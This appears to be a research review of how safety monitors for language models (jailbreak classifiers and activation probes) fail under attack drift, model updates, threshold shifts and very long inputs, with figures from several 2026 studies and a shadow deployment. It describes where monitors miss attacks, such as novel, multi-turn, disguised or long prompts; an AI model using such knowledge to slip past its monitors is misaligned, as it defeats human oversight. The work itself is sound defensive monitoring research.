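A classifier can learn from its own labels if new attacks resemble old ones closely enough. If a new jailbreak shares some phrases with last month's, for example, the classifier recognises the phrases and labels the prompt as an attack, and the next version can learn the rest of the prompt's wording. But if the classifier misses a jailbreak, the prompt enters the training data as harmless, and the next version learns to let it through.

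Piet and colleagues found that the method depends on good labels at the start and frequent retraining. When they began with one week of human labels instead of one month, the classifier trained on its own labels could not reach a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next table gives the share of attacks missed at a false positive rate of 0.3%. At that rate, a classifier that was never retrained missed 4.5% of attacks.

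| Retraining after one week of human labels | Own labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Every month | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Retraining the classifier monthly on its own labels barely helped. At a false positive rate of 1%, the retrained classifier did slightly worse than the one that was never retrained, though the researchers ran these comparisons only once and the differences could be due to chance.

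The method also failed for a classifier in which only the final layer could change. At a 1% false positive rate, this classifier, first trained on a month of human labels, missed 3.6% of attacks without retraining, 4.4% after retraining on its own labels and 0.1% after retraining on human labels. Since it could learn the new attacks from human labels, the failure came from the poor quality of its own labels.

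The classifier did worst on attacks unlike any in its training data. The researchers used existing programs to generate two such kinds of attack. The classifier caught 14% of one kind and 10% of the other, counting only prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model. A second monitor, which evaluates a prompt by its effects on a model instead of its wording, caught 79% and 51%. But on the original data, this monitor missed 4.1% of successful attacks at a 1% false positive rate, so it would work better as a supplement to the classifier than as a replacement.

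An owner can't discover such failures from the classifier's own labels, because it labels every attack it misses as harmless. An owner who retrains the classifier without human labels therefore still needs people to audit it by labeling prompts, including some that it let through.

### How realistic the timeline is

About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks come from a simulation. Piet and colleagues took 76 jailbreak templates from a website where users voted on them, and drew ten attacks for each day. Half the draws favoured templates with many votes, and half favoured templates that were gaining votes quickly. They paired each template with a different harmful request. They counted a template as new on the day its votes peaked, and interpolated the votes between archived copies of the site. The attacks' dates therefore depend partly on these assumptions.

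Each template appears about 40 times on average. A classifier that learns a template in its first week will probably recognise it for months, which favours weekly retraining. If real attackers reword their prompts more often, retraining will help less than it did here.

The researchers also assume that attackers don't know about the classifier or don't try to evade it. Once the classifier is deployed, someone whose prompt is blocked can change it and try again. The researchers also assume that a prompt's correct label never changes, so their test doesn't cover a policy change such as the ban on gambling advertisements.

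Each monthly figure is based on only about 390 attacks, so a miss rate of 5.5% is about 21 attacks, all of which could come from a single popular template. Dated attacks are also scarce for testing drift alarms. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) reports that an alarm detected real jailbreaks in 17 of 20 tests, but the researchers chose when to insert the jailbreaks into the stream.

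### Probes after a model update

When a company updates its language model, a text classifier that reads only prompts still gives each prompt the same score. A probe's score may change, because the updated model computes different activations. The probe's weights were fitted to the old activations and may work poorly on the new ones.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measures how often this happens. Duan trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, to recognise harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts mixed with similar safe ones. He then updated the models, left the probes unchanged, and compared each probe's AUC on the same test prompts before and after the update.

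Some updates quantized the model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. Others fine-tuned it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones, called an adapter. Each case in the next table is one combination of model, probe task, update, layer and random seed.

| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
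|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, adapter kept separate | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA, adapter merged into the model | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a quantized model | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization was much safer than fine-tuning for both models. The exact percentages are less reliable, because the 1,680 fine-tuning cases come from only eight adapters. The cases with separate adapters and those with merged adapters use the same six adapters, and nearly the same probes failed in both.

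The losses also depended on the task. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe prompts from safe lookalikes. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have changed the activations that the personal-information probes used. The high-stakes prompts are synthetic, but excluding them makes the difference between quantization and fine-tuning slightly larger.

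*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) finds that fine-tuning a model to refuse harmful requests damages ordinary probes far more than quantization does. In one case, fine-tuning on 256 examples lowered their performance by 8.1 points. Probes that instead represent each prompt by its similarity to a fixed set of reference prompts lost at most 0.4 points on average under quantization.

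### Realignment without labels

Duan retrained some of the failed probes on the updated models' activations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. The models still represented the difference between, say, harmful and harmless requests, but in a way the old probes could no longer detect.

Realignment uses this fact to repair a probe without new labels:

1. Run the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one.
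2. Fit a matrix A that turns the new activations x′ into approximations of the old ones, so that Ax′ is close to x.
3. Give the unchanged probe Ax′ instead of x′.

Duan tested the repair on 216 cases, of which 111 needed it, and it succeeded in all 111. His standard for success was lenient: recovering half the lost AUC or bringing the AUC above 0.70. But in the best results, probes for personal information returned to an AUC between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The repair failed when he matched activations from different prompts at random, as it should if it depends on a real correspondence between the two models.

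These repairs were tested on two fairly small models and a few kinds of fine-tuning. Restoring the AUC also doesn't ensure that the old threshold still works.

### The threshold after an update

In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested the threshold directly. They fitted probes to public models, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and applied the unchanged probe and threshold to a newer version of the model. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate at least doubled or at least halved. The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, and by Duan's criteria none of the 18 probes had failed.

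| Update | False positive rate, after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught before | Caught after | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base model to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 8B chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% | 83.9% | 0.981 | 0.981 |
| OLMo 2, between two late training stages | 1.05 | 82.9% | 83.7% | 0.986 | 0.986 |

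In the worst case for users, the false positive rate rose from about 1% to 15%. In another case, the probe missed 64% of harmful prompts instead of 26%. Both failures occur when an update moves most scores in the same direction, which changes which prompts reach the threshold but hardly changes their order.

An ordinary update is probably less risky than the count of 11 suggests. Eight of the 11 come from a group of nine comparisons, in most of which the update turned a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model. In the other nine comparisons, most of the updates started from a chat model, and three changed the false positive rate by a factor of two or more. The two groups also differ in their data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the whole difference.

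The repair is simple if the company has kept its harmless prompts. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 of them through the updated model and set a new threshold that flagged 1%. In the group with base models, this brought the average false positive rate on other harmless prompts to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Realignment alone was much less reliable. It preserved the AUC with one common way of fitting the matrix, but the false positive rate at the old threshold still differed from the target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. A company that realigns a probe should also reset its threshold.

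The stored prompts can also reveal the problem. Shire and Kim used the mean and standard deviation of the prompts' scores to estimate the new false positive rate. Across all the layers they tested in the first group, this check flagged 92% of the damaged probes, meaning those whose rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on the AUC flagged only 2% of the damaged probes. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the scores flagged more of the damaged probes than the estimated rate did, but it also flagged 46% of the undamaged ones.

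### Model version as a test axis

Let E(v, t) be a probe's error rate on prompts from period t when model version v processes them. Suppose the builders have labelled prompts from spring, the company updates the model at the end of June, and the error rates are as follows.

| | Spring prompts | July prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 6% |
| Updated model | 12% | 15% |

Users in July get the 15%. A chronological test with the old model gives 6%, because it changes only the dates of the prompts. Running the spring prompts through the updated model gives 12%, which reveals most of the problem before the update goes live. The total increase is

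E(new, July) − E(old, spring) = [E(new, spring) − E(old, spring)] + [E(new, July) − E(new, spring)].

The first bracket is 7 points, and measuring it requires no new labels because a harmful spring prompt is still harmful after the update. The second is 3 points, and measuring it requires labelled prompts from July. July's prompts raised the old model's error by only one point, so the builders can't assume that drift has the same effect on every version.

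Tests on live records often mix the effects of changes in the prompts and changes in the model. If the error rate rises in July, after a June update, the records alone don't show which change caused it. Scoring the same prompts with both versions of the model separates the two effects.

A test set needs enough harmless prompts to check a low false positive rate. Duan's test sets usually held about 150, so a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate flags only one or two of them. About 150 prompts are enough to detect a large fall in AUC but not a doubling of false alarms. Shire and Kim used 2,000 to 6,000 harmless prompts.

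A version should include everything that affects the activations. Shire and Kim compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1, but the newer model also received a standard message before each user's prompt, and they did not separate the message's effect from that of the new weights. A company that changes such a message should run the stored prompts again even if the weights stay the same. It should also do so after quantization, since the test takes little compute and a few of Duan's quantized cases failed.

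Monitors of answers are harder to test this way because the updated model writes new answers, which the old labels may not fit. Running the updated model over the old answers keeps the labels valid and tests whether the probe still works on the updated model's activations, but in use the probe will be applied to answers the updated model wrote. In a small check of 12 cases, Duan found that updates lowered AUC by 0.082 for probes on answers and by 0.030 for probes on prompts.

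### Long inputs

Some important shifts, such as a change in prompt length, have little to do with dates. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) built monitors that detect when users ask Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on both short and very long ones. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

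| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe using short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written instructions | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

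The linear probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens. If a harmful request takes up 100 of 900,000 tokens and raises the score of each by 10, the average rises by only about 0.001. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight, but the weighting it learned from short prompts did not generalize to long ones.

Training on long prompts solved the problem but cost 22 times as much. The probe in the fourth row, which Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments, averages scores over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average, so the rest of the prompt can't lower the score of a short request. But a long prompt gives such methods more chances to raise a false alarm. One variant that relies on the highest-scoring tokens flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

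A chronological test would not reveal this weakness if long attacks were equally rare in the training and test months. Suppose 1% of attacks are long. The attention probe then misses 10.8% of all attacks, hardly more than the 10.0% it misses among short ones. If the company raises the limit on prompt length and 20% of attacks become long, the overall miss rate rises to 25.6%, although the probe's miss rate for each kind of attack is unchanged.

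Builders therefore need a separate result for each kind of input, including those that are still rare. They can make long test prompts before users send any, as Kramár and colleagues did by adding program code to short requests. Real long prompts may differ from these, so the 87.9% is good evidence of a weakness but not an estimate of the miss rate in use.

The selected probe's miss rate varied with the type of attack as well as with length. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of those that another model had disguised. An average over all the test sets hides these differences, and its value depends on how the researchers weight each set. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks, because attacks are very rare.

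### Figures from live traffic

Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed the probes now used in Gemini, but their results come from assembled test sets. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic, by contrast, tested a new monitor on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They used a shadow deployment, a trial in which a monitor scores real traffic without affecting users. A probe checked all the traffic and passed about 5.5% of it to a larger text classifier. Together, the probe and classifier would have refused 0.05% of queries.

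If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the 0.05% refusal rate means the monitor wrongly refused at most about 0.05% of harmless queries. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful queries the monitor missed, since a monitor that catches nothing also refuses very little. It also covers only one month, so it can't show a trend.

Cunningham and colleagues also give evidence that a threshold can produce a different refusal rate on live traffic than on the data used to set it. For three earlier systems, they set thresholds with a target refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots and the source of the harmless prompts in the jailbreak study. On live traffic, the systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. The third system's target applied only to the second of its two stages, which may explain part of its low rate. The rates of the other two still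 differed by a factor of almost two.

Anthropic paid people to look for attacks that the monitor missed. They found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, while testers of the earlier two-stage system had found five in 569,000. At that earlier rate, testers would find an average of 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 48% of the time, so finding only one is weak evidence that the new monitor is better. Anthropic had also changed the rewards and the target questions before testing the two-stage system, which complicates comparisons with older systems.

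Red-team tests have an advantage over recorded attacks because the attackers can respond to the monitor. But the attackers' success rate is not the monitor's miss rate on live traffic, where few people spend dozens of hours on an attack. Estimating that miss rate requires an audit of live traffic. Because misses are rare, the audit needs a large sample or one selected by score.

A company can also record the model version and the share of traffic that its probe flags each day, which requires no labels. If a probe normally passes 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier and the share jumps to 15% on the day of an update, the threshold is the first thing to check. A sudden fall is just as important, even though users don't complain about it, because the larger classifier never receives an attack that the probe doesn't pass on.
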